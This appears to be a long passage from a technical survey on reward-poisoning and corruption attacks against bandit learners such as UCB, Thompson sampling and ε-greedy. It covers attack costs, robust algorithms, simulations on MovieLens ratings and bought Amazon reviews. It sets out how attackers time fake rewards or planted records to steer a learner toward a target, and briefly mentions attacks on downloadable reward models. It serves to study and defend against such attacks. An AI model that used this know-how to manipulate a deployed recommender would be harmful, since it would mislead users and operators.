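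The random choice matters for the following reason. Suppose an epoch has N rounds and the learner plans n pulls of some arm, so it picks that arm with probability n/N in each round. The adversary changes the arm's rewards by a total of C over the epoch. The learner sees only a share n/N of those changes, and it averages them over n pulls, so they shift the arm's average by about

(C · n/N) / n = C/N.

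The number of pulls cancels out, so a rarely pulled arm is as hard to discredit as a frequently pulled one. With high probability, BARBAR's regret is of order KC + Σ log T/Δ, up to another logarithmic factor. The learner does not need an estimate of C.

Some dependence on the corruption budget C is unavoidable. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms whose rewards are always 0 and 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the rewards with probability 1/2, which uses a budget of about C. During these rounds the arms look identical, so the learner can only guess and loses about C in total reward.

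The factor K in BARBAR's bound comes from its epoch schedule. If the adversary uses its whole corruption budget in one epoch to make all the arms look tied, the algorithm gives every arm as many pulls in the next epoch as the apparent leader would normally get. That epoch becomes about K times as long, and the learner loses about (K − 1)C in it. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the epoch lengths in advance and give all spare rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. Their regret is of order C + Σ log² T/Δ, plus a term that does not grow with T. Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin had already reached C + Σ log T/Δ in 2021, with a method that solves an optimisation problem in every round. Hu and Chen's bound has an extra logarithm, but their learner needs less computation and is easier to spread over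 several machines.

### What changes when the attacker sees the pull

In the attack model, the attacker alters rewards only in rounds when the learner pulls the arm in question. The whole budget C therefore goes to that arm's n pulls and shifts its average by C/n instead of C/N. If the learner pulls an arm 1,000 times in an epoch of 100,000 rounds, a budget of 500 shifts that arm's average by 0.005 in the corruption model and by 0.5 in the attack model.

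The ratio between the two is N/n, the inverse of the probability of pulling the arm. Di and Gu (2026) describe the same problem for learners such as EXP3 in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. An attacker can wait until the learner pulls an unlikely arm and then falsify the reward, which the learner magnifies when it divides by that arm's probability. Random choice still helps such a learner explore, but it no longer hides the chosen arm from the attacker.

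### Widening the intervals when the budget is known

A learner that can't dilute the false rewards can still refuse to judge an arm on too few of them. After N pulls, a total change of C can move an arm's average by at most C/N. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses this in a version of elimination that takes C, or an upper limit on it, as an input. The learner pulls the remaining arms equally often and drops an arm only when its average is below the highest average by more than

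2 · ( √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N ).

The first term allows for noise and the second for the attacker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never drops the best arm. It drops an inferior arm once each term is at most Δ/8, where Δ is that arm's gap to the best one. This happens after at most

64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ

pulls. Each pull loses Δ, so the arm adds at most 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C to the regret. The gap has disappeared from the second term because a nearly tied arm takes longer to rule out but loses less on each pull. Over all the arms, the regret is of order

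Σ log T/Δ + KC.

The widened interval comes from Lykouris and colleagues. Their theorem includes a C/Δ term for each arm, although they remark later in the paper that C alone would suffice.

A problem that Zuo uses to test defences shows how much reward the learner loses under this protection. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.2. The run lasts 100,000 rounds, and the attacker has a budget of 1,000, which it spends turning each 1 from the better arm into a 0. If we ignore noise and set δ = 0.05, the attacker runs out after 2,000 pulls of the better arm, when that arm's average is still 0. The widened interval stops the learner from dropping it. Genuine rewards then raise the average, and the learner drops the inferior arm after about 13,000 pulls of each. It has lost about 3,900 in reward by then and loses nothing afterwards.

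If nobody attacks, the same learner still loses about 2,800, because it has to collect enough data to rule out an attack. With C set to zero, it would lose only about 210. Setting C too low is far worse than setting it too high, because an attacker with a budget of about 7,400 could keep the better arm's average at 0 for 14,900 pulls, and a learner with C set to 1,000 would then drop that arm for good.

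### Why the regret must grow with the number of arms

Every learner faces the term KC, not just this algorithm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves this with an argument that Bogunovic and colleagues first made for linear bandits.

Suppose a learner faces one of K possible problems. In problem k, arm k always gives a small reward x and every other arm gives 0. The attacker changes every reward of x to 0. Each change uses x of the attacker's total budget C, so the attacker can hide the good arm for C/x pulls of that arm. Until then, the learner receives only zeros in every problem, so its choices can't depend on which arm is good.

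Now look at the first (C/x)·(K/2) rounds, for an even number of arms. At most half of the arms can have more than C/x pulls in that time, so at least K/2 arms have C/x or fewer. Suppose the good arm is one of those. The learner has pulled it at most C/x times and has lost x in every other round, so its regret is at least

(C/x)·(K/2 − 1)·x = C·(K/2 − 1).

With 20 arms, a budget of 1,000 and x = 0.1, the attacker can hide the good arm for 10,000 pulls, and the learner loses at least 9,000 in the first 100,000 rounds. (For two arms the formula gives zero, but the example of the swapped rewards also works in the attack model and gives a bound of order C.)

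The corruption model has no such factor. In that model, hiding the good arm uses some of the adversary's budget in every round, whichever arm the learner pulls, so the adversary can hide it for only C/x rounds in total, however many arms there are. The learner loses at most about C in those rounds. In the attack model, the attacker uses none of its budget in rounds when the learner pulls a wrong arm.

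Later work extended the result to harder settings. Di and Gu cite a 2020 algorithm by Yang and colleagues that handles rewards with no fixed distribution and has regret of order √(KT log K) + KC log T. In linear bandits, the number of features d takes the place of K. He and colleagues reached d√T + dC in 2022 by giving less weight to observations the learner was more uncertain about. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the standard benchmark is now a sum of this kind, with C added to the ordinary regret.

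In October 2026, Di and Gu proved the same rate for linear bandits in which an adversary also sets the true rewards. They assign each arm a radius that can only grow, and this radius, instead of the inverse of the arm's probability, limits how far one false reward can move the estimates. With infinitely many arms, their method needs a grid of size exponential in d, so no efficient algorithm with this rate is known yet. They also assume that the learner knows C.

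### When the learner doesn't know the budget

An operator rarely knows how much an attacker can change the rewards, so the easiest approach is to assume a budget. If the learner runs widened elimination with an assumed budget of √(T/K), its regret is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms, as long as the attacker's actual budget is no larger. For two arms and a million rounds, the assumed budget is about 700. The learner has no guarantee against a larger attack.

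*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* offers phased elimination as a less rigid alternative. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, and the learner judges the arms on that phase's rewards alone. The attack budget that the learner assumes starts at √(T/K) and later halves with each phase, reaching about 1 by the end. Once it falls below the real budget C, the attacker may be able to make the learner drop the best arm.

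By then, though, the phases are long. Suppose the real budget is C, and the learner assumes a budget of c in a phase that gives each arm n pulls. If it drops the best arm in that phase, it keeps one that is worse by at most 2(C − c)/n. With two arms, a million rounds and C = 100, the assumed budget first falls below the real one in a phase of 8,192 rounds, when it is 64. Each arm gets 4,096 pulls in that phase, so a learner that drops the best arm loses at most 72/4,096, or about 0.018, per round. Over the rest of the run, that adds up to at most about 17,000.

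In general, the loss per round after the first mistake is at most of order KC/L, where L is the length of the phase. The assumed budget needs only about log₂ C further halvings to reach 1, so the remaining phases last at most about C·L rounds. Multiplying the two gives KC², and the full bound is of order

√(KT) + KC²,

ignoring logarithms.

The paper's other method uses model selection to handle the unknown budget. It sets up about log₂ T copies of widened elimination, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each copy stops dropping arms after a set number of pulls, which limits its regret when arms are nearly tied. A second bandit algorithm treats the copies as its arms and learns which one earns the most. The regret is of order KC√T if the second algorithm is CORRAL, and of order √(KC)·T^(2/3) if it is EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3.

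The second bound is useful for larger attacks. Ignoring K and logarithms, it is lower than phased elimination's bound once C exceeds T^(4/9), and it stays below T until C reaches T^(2/3). For a million rounds, these thresholds are about 460 and 10,000. When nobody attacks, however, it is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for phased elimination.

The proof for model selection applies a general theorem about choosing between stochastic bandit algorithms. It doesn't separately cover an attacker who waits for rounds in which the second algorithm tries a copy it seldom uses. CORRAL and EXP3.P both divide by the probability of a choice, the step that Di and Gu identify as vulnerable, so this part of the result deserves a closer check.

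A more basic difficulty is that assuming a fixed budget gives guarantees at least as good as those of all three adaptive methods. Phased elimination's bound is below T only while C is below √(T/K). Over that range, widened elimination with an assumed budget of √(T/K) has regret of order √(KT), without the term KC². An operator who can accept regret of order T^(2/3) can likewise set the assumed budget to T^(2/3)/K and do better than model selection with EXP3.P wherever that method's bound is nontrivial. The case for adapting is therefore practical. The paper expects phased elimination to do better than a fixed budget in ordinary use, especially when the real attack is small.

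### Budgets of √T and budgets of T

The limit from the earlier two-world argument applies to all of these methods. If a learner's regret without an attack is of order √T, an attacker with a budget of order √T can defeat it. Phased elimination is an easy case to work through.

In world B from that argument, the arms have means of 0.5 and 1, and the attacker makes the better arm's rewards appear to be 0. Suppose the game lasts a million rounds, with δ = 0.05 and no noise. The learner keeps the better arm through the first eleven phases because the assumed budget is still large compared with the number of pulls. In the twelfth, it pulls each arm 2,048 times with an assumed budget of 128, then drops the better arm. By then it has pulled that arm 4,095 times, and the attacker has altered the rewards by a total of 4,095. The learner loses 0.5 in nearly every remaining round, which brings its total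 loss over the million rounds to about 498,000.

If the run were a hundred times as long, the attack cost would be about 33,000, only eight times as much. As a share of the rounds, it would fall from 0.4% to 0.03%.

In the corruption model, the same deception would cost 1,000,000, one unit for every round. No other attack could succeed at a lower order of cost, because Hu and Chen's algorithm has regret of order C plus logarithmic terms, which is proportional to T only if C is. Ignoring the difference between the two models may therefore overstate the size of attack a learner can withstand by a factor of about √T.

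### Exploring at a constant rate

Zuo concludes that regret is the wrong target in the attack model and proposes a more modest one. The learner should collect a total reward of at least

(1 − ε) · (reward of always pulling the best arm) − o(T)

whenever the attack budget is o(T). The factor 1 − ε is a competitive ratio. Zuo's first algorithm reaches it by pulling the arm with the highest average most of the time and every other arm with a constant probability ρ. This is ε-greedy with an exploration rate that never falls.

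After t rounds, every arm has very probably been pulled at least ρt/2 times, so the attacker can have shifted each arm's average reward by at most 2C/(ρt). Once t exceeds 16C/(ρΔ), where Δ is the gap between an inferior arm and the best one, the shift is at most Δ/8, which is too small to reverse the order of the two arms. If C is o(T), this happens after a vanishing fraction of the run. The learner doesn't need to know C.

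Suppose the learner in Zuo's problem, where the arms have means of 0.5 and 0.2, pulls the arm that appears worse 5% of the time. The attacker again erases every success of the better arm. The arithmetic below ignores noise.

- The better arm gets 5% of the rounds and succeeds in half of them, so the attacker spends 0.025 per round and its budget of 1,000 lasts 40,000 rounds.
- By then the learner has pulled the better arm 2,000 times and recorded nothing but zeros.
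- With genuine rewards, the arm's average after n pulls is 0.5·(n − 2,000)/n. This reaches 0.2 at n = 3,333.
- The missing 1,333 pulls take another 26,667 rounds at the 5% rate, so the better arm regains the lead near round 66,700.

Zuo's general formula would allow more than a million rounds for this, so the proof is cautious by a factor of about 16.

The learner loses about 19,000 in reward before the turning point. After that, it loses 0.3 in 5% of the rounds, an average of 0.015 per round, indefinitely. This is 3% of the best arm's reward, so over a very long run the learner collects 97% of the optimum. Over these 100,000 rounds it collects about 30,500, or 61% of the possible 50,000.

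A higher rate shortens the first part and makes the second more expensive.

| Exploration rate | Better arm regains the lead | Loss under attack | Loss with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | after the run ends | 29,400 | 600 |
| 5% | round 66,700 | 19,500 | 1,500 |
| 10% | round 33,300 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% | round 16,700 | 9,000 | 6,000 |

The best exploration rate against this attack is about 18%, which loses just under 9,000. Widened elimination loses less than half as much on the same problem. With no attack, it also loses less than half as much as 20% exploration does. But its advantage depends on a correct limit for C, and it can't recover once it has dropped the better arm. The exploring learner recovers from any attack that eventually ends.

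Zuo's second algorithm replaces the fixed rate with a softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. It pulls each arm with probability proportional to

exp(λ · average / highest average).

A larger λ concentrates the pulls on the leading arm. Zuo takes the idea from behavioural economics, where it describes people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. Unlike constant exploration, this rule rarely pulls arms that look much worse than the leading arm and more often pulls those that look nearly as good.

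This is sensible without an attacker, but it gives an attacker a new way to interfere, because making the best arm look worse also makes the learner pull it less often. With λ = 3, the learner in the example pulls the better arm in 4.7% of the rounds while that arm's average is 0. The attacker's budget lasts about 42,000 rounds, and the arm regains the lead near round 50,000. This is sooner than with 5% exploration because the learner pulls the arm more often as its average recovers. But the learner then keeps pulling the inferior arm 14% of the time, which reduces its reward to 8.5% below the optimum.

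Zuo's proof sets λ to 2K/ε. For two arms and a target of 90%, λ is 40, and an arm with an average reward of 0 would need more than 10²⁰ rounds to get 2,000 pulls. The theorem covers only sufficiently long runs, which at that setting are longer than any that could take place.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network trained on bandit problems in which an attacker falsifies the rewards. In its bandit tests, larger attack budgets raised the regret of Thompson sampling and of a similar network without this training, while the adversarially trained network learned to recover from the attack. Training against a weak attacker also seemed to protect the network from attackers with three and five times the budget. This evidence is experimental, and an attacker designed with knowledge of the trained network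 might still do better.

### Checking some rewards against the truth

The learners described so far receive rewards only after the attacker has had a chance to alter them. In the setting that Rangi and colleagues study, the learner can, in any round, request the true reward of the arm it has just pulled through a secure channel or an audit. These checks are expensive, so the goal is to use as few as possible.

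The simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, checks every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with a failure probability of at most 1/T, it pulls that arm for the rest of the run. The attacker can falsify all the later rewards without effect, because the learner no longer uses them. The expected number of checks is of order Σ log T/Δ². The regret is of order Σ log T/Δ, the same order as for a good learner with no attacker. Both results hold for any attack budget.

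For example, the exploring phase could use ordinary elimination, with the earlier interval and C set to zero. In the problem with means of 0.5 and 0.2, this takes about 1,085 pulls of each arm if we ignore noise. The learner checks about 2,200 of the 100,000 rewards and loses about 330. It would lose the same 330 against an attacker with no limit, whereas widened elimination lost 3,900 against an attacker limited to 1,000.

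The number of checks grows quickly as the gap shrinks. On the news site, where the two click rates differ by 0.01, the same procedure would need more than a million checks of each article, so it wouldn't finish within a million visitors. A procedure that accounts for how rarely visitors click would need fewer checks, but still a great many.

Secure-ETC may, with small probability, go on exploring until the run ends, so Rangi and colleagues also give a version of UCB that mixes checked and unchecked rounds and has guarantees of the same order. They prove that the number of checks cannot be of lower order for any learner, because with only order (log T)^(1−a) checks, for some a between 0 and 1, an attacker can push the regret above order log T. This is another form of the Lai and Robbins limit, since an attacker who controls every unchecked reward can make those rewards uninformative, and the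 checked ones must then supply all the evidence that a learner normally gets from its pulls.

Suppose instead that the operator can afford only B checks, whatever the gaps turn out to be. Shared among K arms, they determine each arm's mean to within about √(K/B). An attacker with an unlimited budget can hide any difference smaller than that, so on the hardest problems the regret is at least of order

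T·√(K/B).

Quadrupling the number of checks halves this figure. If each check counts as one unit of lost reward, the total of regret and checks is at least of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. This is consistent with the logarithmic result, which keeps the gaps fixed while T grows, because here the gap shrinks to whatever size is hardest for the given B.

Checks can also supplement a learner that already resists corruption. Secure-BARBAR, which Rangi and colleagues built from the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, checks each arm's first B/K pulls. In later epochs, it doesn't let an arm's average move outside a band around the checked average. In the corruption model its regret is of order

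min{ C, T/√B },

ignoring logarithms and the number of arms, plus the usual Σ log T/Δ. Without checks, no learner can do better than order C. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the second term is about 10,000, so the checks start to help when the adversary's budget exceeds roughly that figure.

For the attack model, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for a learner that knows C. They leave open the case where checks are limited and the budget is unknown, which most operators would face. A check confirms only that the learner received the reward the system recorded. If a bot visits the news site and never clicks, the recorded zero is genuine, and an audit of the data pipeline would not flag it.

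## What simulations, recorded data and field observations show

Most of the figures in the earlier sections come from formulas, often with the noise left out. Researchers have tested these formulas mostly on simulated learners, sometimes with mean rewards taken from real film ratings. The evidence from a working platform concerns sellers who pay for favourable reviews, and the algorithm that uses those reviews is secret.

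### Simulated attacks on ε-greedy and UCB

Jun and colleagues tested their 2018 attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards. They ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds against ε-greedy with exploration probability 1/t. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms and σ = 0.1, the learner pulled the target arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds with the attack and 6 times without it.

Exploration explains nearly all of both counts. Each arm gets one pull at the start and about four random pulls after that, so whichever arm is neglected ends up with five or six. The attack only determines which arm gets the rest. The figure of 6 probably comes from a typical run rather than an average, because in some runs the better arm's first reward falls below the target's mean. A learner that explores this little can then stay with the target for hundreds of rounds even without an attack.

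The average attack cost rose in proportion to log t, and more steeply for larger gaps. This follows from the exploration schedule, which adds about 1.15 random pulls of the better arm for each tenfold increase in run length. Jun and colleagues also checked the effect of noise by plotting log cost against log log T, where a cost of order √(log T) has slope 1/2 and a cost of order log T has slope 1. With a gap of 1, every curve eventually approached slope 1, though later for noisier rewards, as their theorem predicts. The range is narrow, however, because log t grows only from 4.6 to 11.5 between round 100 and round 100,000.

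In 100 simulated trials of ten million rounds each, a UCB learner under attack pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds. Those 2 rounds were its first pull of the better arm and the pull on which the attacker first cut the reward deeply. Without the attack, the learner pulled the target in 156 rounds, close to the 145 given by the formula 9σ² log T/Δ² for a gap of Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1.

The attacker's margin Δ₀ determines whether UCB returns after that cut. With σ = 0.1 and no noise, UCB does not return within ten million rounds if Δ₀ is at least about 0.23. A larger Δ₀ also lowered the attack cost in the simulations. The average cost jumped at the start and then grew slowly, because the later returns came at different times in different runs.

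In runs of 10,000 rounds, Jun and colleagues confirmed that subtracting a constant from rewards works when the constant exceeds the gap and fails when it doesn't. They also confirmed that raising the target arm's rewards has a cost proportional to the number of rounds, T.

### What a small edit to the log looks like

Liu and Shroff tested their edits to stored rewards in 1,000 trials, each with five arms and a log of 1,000 rounds. The target's mean reward was 0, the other four means were random numbers between 0 and 1, and σ was 0.1. In every trial, the learner would choose the target next with at least the required probability after the edit.

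That success rate adds little to the theory, because the attacker's optimization problem already requires this outcome and always has a solution. The size of the edits is more informative. Liu and Shroff measure it as the Euclidean norm of the reward changes divided by that of the original rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

The ratios are small because a learner that has settled on the best arm leaves few records of the target. The smallest edit that works raises the target's rewards by roughly the whole gap and barely changes the others. If the target has N_K records in a log of T rounds, the ratio is about √(N_K/T). ε-greedy pulls the target about twice in 1,000 rounds, for a ratio of 4.5%. Liu and Shroff's version of Thompson sampling usually pulls it once, for a ratio of 3%. The ratio is lower still for UCB because of the target's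 exploration bonus.

Nearly all of the change behind a 3% ratio can be in one record. If the best arm's mean is 0.8, the attacker raises the target arm's only reward from about 0 to about 0.8, an increase of eight times the noise level. A check on individual records could flag that reward even though the log as a whole has barely changed.

Liu and Shroff also ran 100 trials of ACE, their attack for when the learner's algorithm is unknown, over 100,000 rounds. They interpret the results as confirming that the attack's cost grows logarithmically. Longer runs would be needed to distinguish this from the faster growth calculated earlier for UCB.

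### Measured costs against UCB and Thompson sampling

Zuo ran the newer attacks for a million rounds on two arms, with gaps and noise levels (σ) of 0.1, 1 and 2, and ran the 2018 attack on UCB for comparison. The paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number of runs averaged. With a gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, the average attack cost against UCB was 129.4 for the 2018 attack and 2.4 for the newer one.

The table gives the measured costs for a gap of 1. The figures in brackets are calculated from the formulas, with δ = 0.05 and no noise.

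| Noise level σ | 2018 attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 (137) | 2.4 (2.4) | 13.9 (13.9) |
| 1 | 241.7 (249) | 15.9 (15.4) | 19.7 (19.5) |
| 2 | 367.6 (373) | 30.7 (29.8) | 25.0 (25.8) |

With Δ₀ = σ, UCB pulls the better arm about 124 times under the 2018 attack, and each of those pulls adds roughly the gap plus σ to the attack cost. Under Zuo's attacks, the learner pulled the better arm at most twice in each trial.

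The gap affects the cost of Zuo's newer attack much less than that of the 2018 attack. At σ = 0.1, raising the gap from 0.1 to 2 increased the cost of the 2018 attack from 23.6 to 247.3 and the cost of Zuo's from 1.3 to 3.6.

For Thompson sampling, the bracketed figures use the smaller constants from Zuo's cost proof. Its attack cost rises more slowly with σ than UCB's, as the theory predicts, and becomes the lower of the two somewhere between σ = 1 and σ = 2.

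The close match supports the formulas for the first cut but does not test √(log T) growth, because Zuo reports these costs at only one horizon. The first cut usually keeps UCB away from the attacked arm far beyond that horizon, so the measured cost would hardly change between ten thousand rounds and a billion. The attack also needs unbounded rewards. At σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the learner receives a reward about 24σ below the arm's mean.

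Zuo's simulations of the two exploring defences showed the trade-off described in the previous section.

### Turning film ratings into arms

In their 2026 paper on planted records, Zeng and colleagues used MovieLens-25M, a public collection of film ratings. They treated each film as an arm and converted ratings of four stars or more to a reward of 1 and lower ratings to 0. The film's share of high ratings was the arm's mean reward, and each pull drew a new reward that was 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise.

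With ten films, the bandit problem keeps only ten numbers from the whole collection and drops who gave each rating, when, and what else that person liked. It also assumes that the people who chose to watch and rate a film are typical of everyone who might be recommended it. The rewards are independent and their means never change, as the theorems require, because the experiment generates them that way. These tests therefore measure how the attacks perform at realistic mean rewards, but not whether real viewers' ratings behave like rewards from a bandit arm.

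In 2025, Zeng and colleagues used MovieLens in much the same way for experiments on fake records added during learning. They acknowledge that their model leaves out user identities and collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from other people's ratings. Their learner also accepts every record without filtering or auditing.

### Fake ratings posted during learning

In the 2025 test, Zeng and colleagues sampled ten films and made the least popular one the target. They ran UCB 20 times at each of several horizons, up to a million rounds. At the longest horizon, the learner chose the target in 99.68% of rounds. The result was the same whether the attacker posted all the fake ratings for a film at once or in batches of at most ten.

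Most of the missing 0.32% comes from the attacker's waiting time. With the margin used in the test, the attacker posts nothing about a film until UCB has shown it 346 times. For the nine other films, that adds up to 3,114 rounds, or 0.31% of the run.

When the same fake ratings were posted at random times, the algorithm chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds. By the time most of the fake ratings arrive, the leading films already have so many genuine ratings that a few more bad ones hardly move their averages. The comparison confirms that timing matters, but simply posting many bad ratings at launch would have been a stronger baseline than random posting.

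This test also provides little evidence about unpopular targets. If the lowest valid rating counts as 0, the attack's margin of 0.3 alone rules out any film with an average rating below 0.3 as a target.

Zeng and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on ten arms whose means ran from 0.9 down to 0.45. After an average of 17.65 fake records, about two for each of the nine better arms, the learner chose the worst arm in 99.99% of a million rounds.

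But those records can't have resembled genuine ones. The attacker waits for 14 genuine rewards from each arm. With two fake records added, the learner's draws for that arm have a standard deviation of 1/4. The most extreme of a million draws lies nearly five standard deviations from the average, so the attacker has to push the average down to about −0.7 to keep the arm from winning again. For an arm with a mean of 0.7, this takes two fake rewards of about −11 each, while genuine rewards vary by only about 0.05 around the mean. The experiment shows that a few fake records are enough when the permitted range of rewards is very wide, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the attacker would need far more.

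### Promoting a film that hardly anyone likes

The 2026 experiment avoids this problem by using only zeros and ones. The target film, *Glitter*, has the smallest positive mean in the dataset, with 11 high ratings out of 669 (1.6%). The other arms are the remaining films with the most ratings. The log holds five genuine ratings of each film, and the attacker adds all its fake records before UCB goes live.

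UCB then chose *Glitter* in every live round of every trial, for every horizon and number of films tested. The theorem's bound allows the attack to fail in up to 5% of runs, so it is somewhat loose here.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with an attacker who sets the reward to 0 whenever UCB picks a film other than *Glitter*. After a million rounds, UCB was still choosing other films nearly half the time. This matches its formula, because *Glitter*'s average is only 0.016 above zero, so UCB keeps returning to the other films until it has shown each of the nine about 53,000 times, or about 480,000 altered rounds in total. The formulas give about 125,000 fake ratings for the attack with planted records.

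The attack cost with planted records was consistently lower, and the advantage grew with the number of films. As the runs got longer, the cost approached the theoretical minimum and the share of records praising *Glitter* approached two thirds. Both trends agree with the theorems. However, the choice of target favours this attack, because planting praise is no longer worthwhile once a fair share of viewers like the film.

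An attack cost that grows more slowly than T can still be large at these horizons. The formula implies that one record in eight is fake in a run of a million rounds.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the three-phase attack of Xu and colleagues, which must alter many rounds when the target is unpopular. When the target is *Glitter*, one of ten films, the attack's leading formula gives about 510,000 altered rounds out of a million.

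Thompson sampling also chose the target in every live round. Planting records had a lower attack cost than setting the other arms' rewards to zero, except with the smallest number of films. In that case, zeroing rewards had the lower attack cost, but the learner did not choose the target in every round.

Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on ε-greedy with simulated arms, running each setting 50 times. The learner picked the target arm whenever it was not exploring. With ten arms and a million rounds, the attacker in their construction plants about 30,600 records, half of them favorable to the target arm.

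### Bought reviews on Amazon

Fake feedback also exists outside simulations. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied sellers who recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were asking for five-star reviews. On an average day in 2020, about 23 such groups were active, with some 16,000 members each.

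The seller asks a recruit to find the product by searching for certain keywords, buy it, wait about ten days and post a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price and, for about 15% of products, adds a payment that averages $6.24. This scheme resembles the fake-record model of Zeng and colleagues. The recruit also leaves a record of a search that ended in a purchase, which a ranking system could learn from.

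He and colleagues compared these products with 2,714 competitors that they had not seen buying reviews. The changes below are relative to the weeks before the first Facebook post. A lower number means a better search position or sales rank.

| Outcome | First two weeks | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | up 0.11 stars | no clear change |
| New reviews per week | up 56% | up 38% |
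| Position in search results | down 34% | down 35% |
| Sales rank | down 23% | down 22% |

Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Some of those units went to the recruits, and the sellers advertised more and cut prices slightly at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviews.

The 2022 journal version of *The Market for Fake Reviews* reports that buying reviews had a large causal effect on sales. To isolate this effect, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions got no boost in positive reviews but were otherwise similar, so they could serve as a control group.

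The gains faded when the recruiting stopped. Sales fell, the share of one-star reviews rose, and ratings fell below their level at the start of the campaign. Only the better search position lasted, for at least two months. The fall in ratings fits the theory, in which genuine rewards dilute praise for the target. Amazon shows shoppers many products at once, so rivals keep collecting sales and reviews. A bandit algorithm that had been steered to the target would stop showing the rivals, so it would not collect the feedback on them that could correct its choice.

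### What a fake review costs

In the theory of planted records, every fake record adds one to the cost. On Amazon, the price of a fake review depends on whose product it is about. He and colleagues' formula gives a cost of about $19 per favourable review for a seller's own $25 product that costs $15 to make, because most of the purchase price comes back to the seller. An unfavourable review of a rival's $25 product would cost about $27, and the seller would share the benefit with all the other competitors, so He and colleagues think sellers are unlikely to buy bad reviews of rivals.

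At these prices, an attacker using the best attack on UCB would still spend two thirds of the money on favourable records, the same share as when every record costs the same. But the attacker would buy about 2.8 favourable records for each unfavourable one, instead of 2. In the earlier example of a restaurant that nobody likes, the 59,400 records would cost about $1.3 million. Attacks of that size are more plausible where a record costs almost nothing, as a click might.

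Platforms also remove fake feedback, but none of the simulated learners do. Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of the reviews of the sampled products, after an average delay of more than 100 days. For a UCB learner, deleting fake criticism of a rival would raise the rival's average and restore its exploration bonus, so the learner would try it again. But half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so a seller could get most of the benefit before the reviews were deleted.

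### Whether anyone has steered a deployed bandit

None of these studies documents an attacker steering a deployed bandit algorithm towards a target. He and colleagues observed ratings, sales and search positions, but not how Amazon's software ranks products. The higher positions could come from an algorithm that learned from the bought reviews, from extra purchases by shoppers who believed them, or from the additional advertising. Even if the ranking system includes a bandit, a product that moves up the search results is still far from getting nearly all the pulls.

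The attack by Hosseini and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest to a test on a real component. It targeted reward models that anyone can download, and they ran it on stored images with no live users.

To show that a deployed bandit algorithm had been successfully attacked, an investigator would need its record of choices and rewards, plus independent evidence of the true rewards. Usually only the operator has the record, and even the operator may lack independent evidence. The record alone may not be enough because, as the example of the two worlds showed, a learner's data can look exactly the same after a successful attack as when the target really is the best arm.
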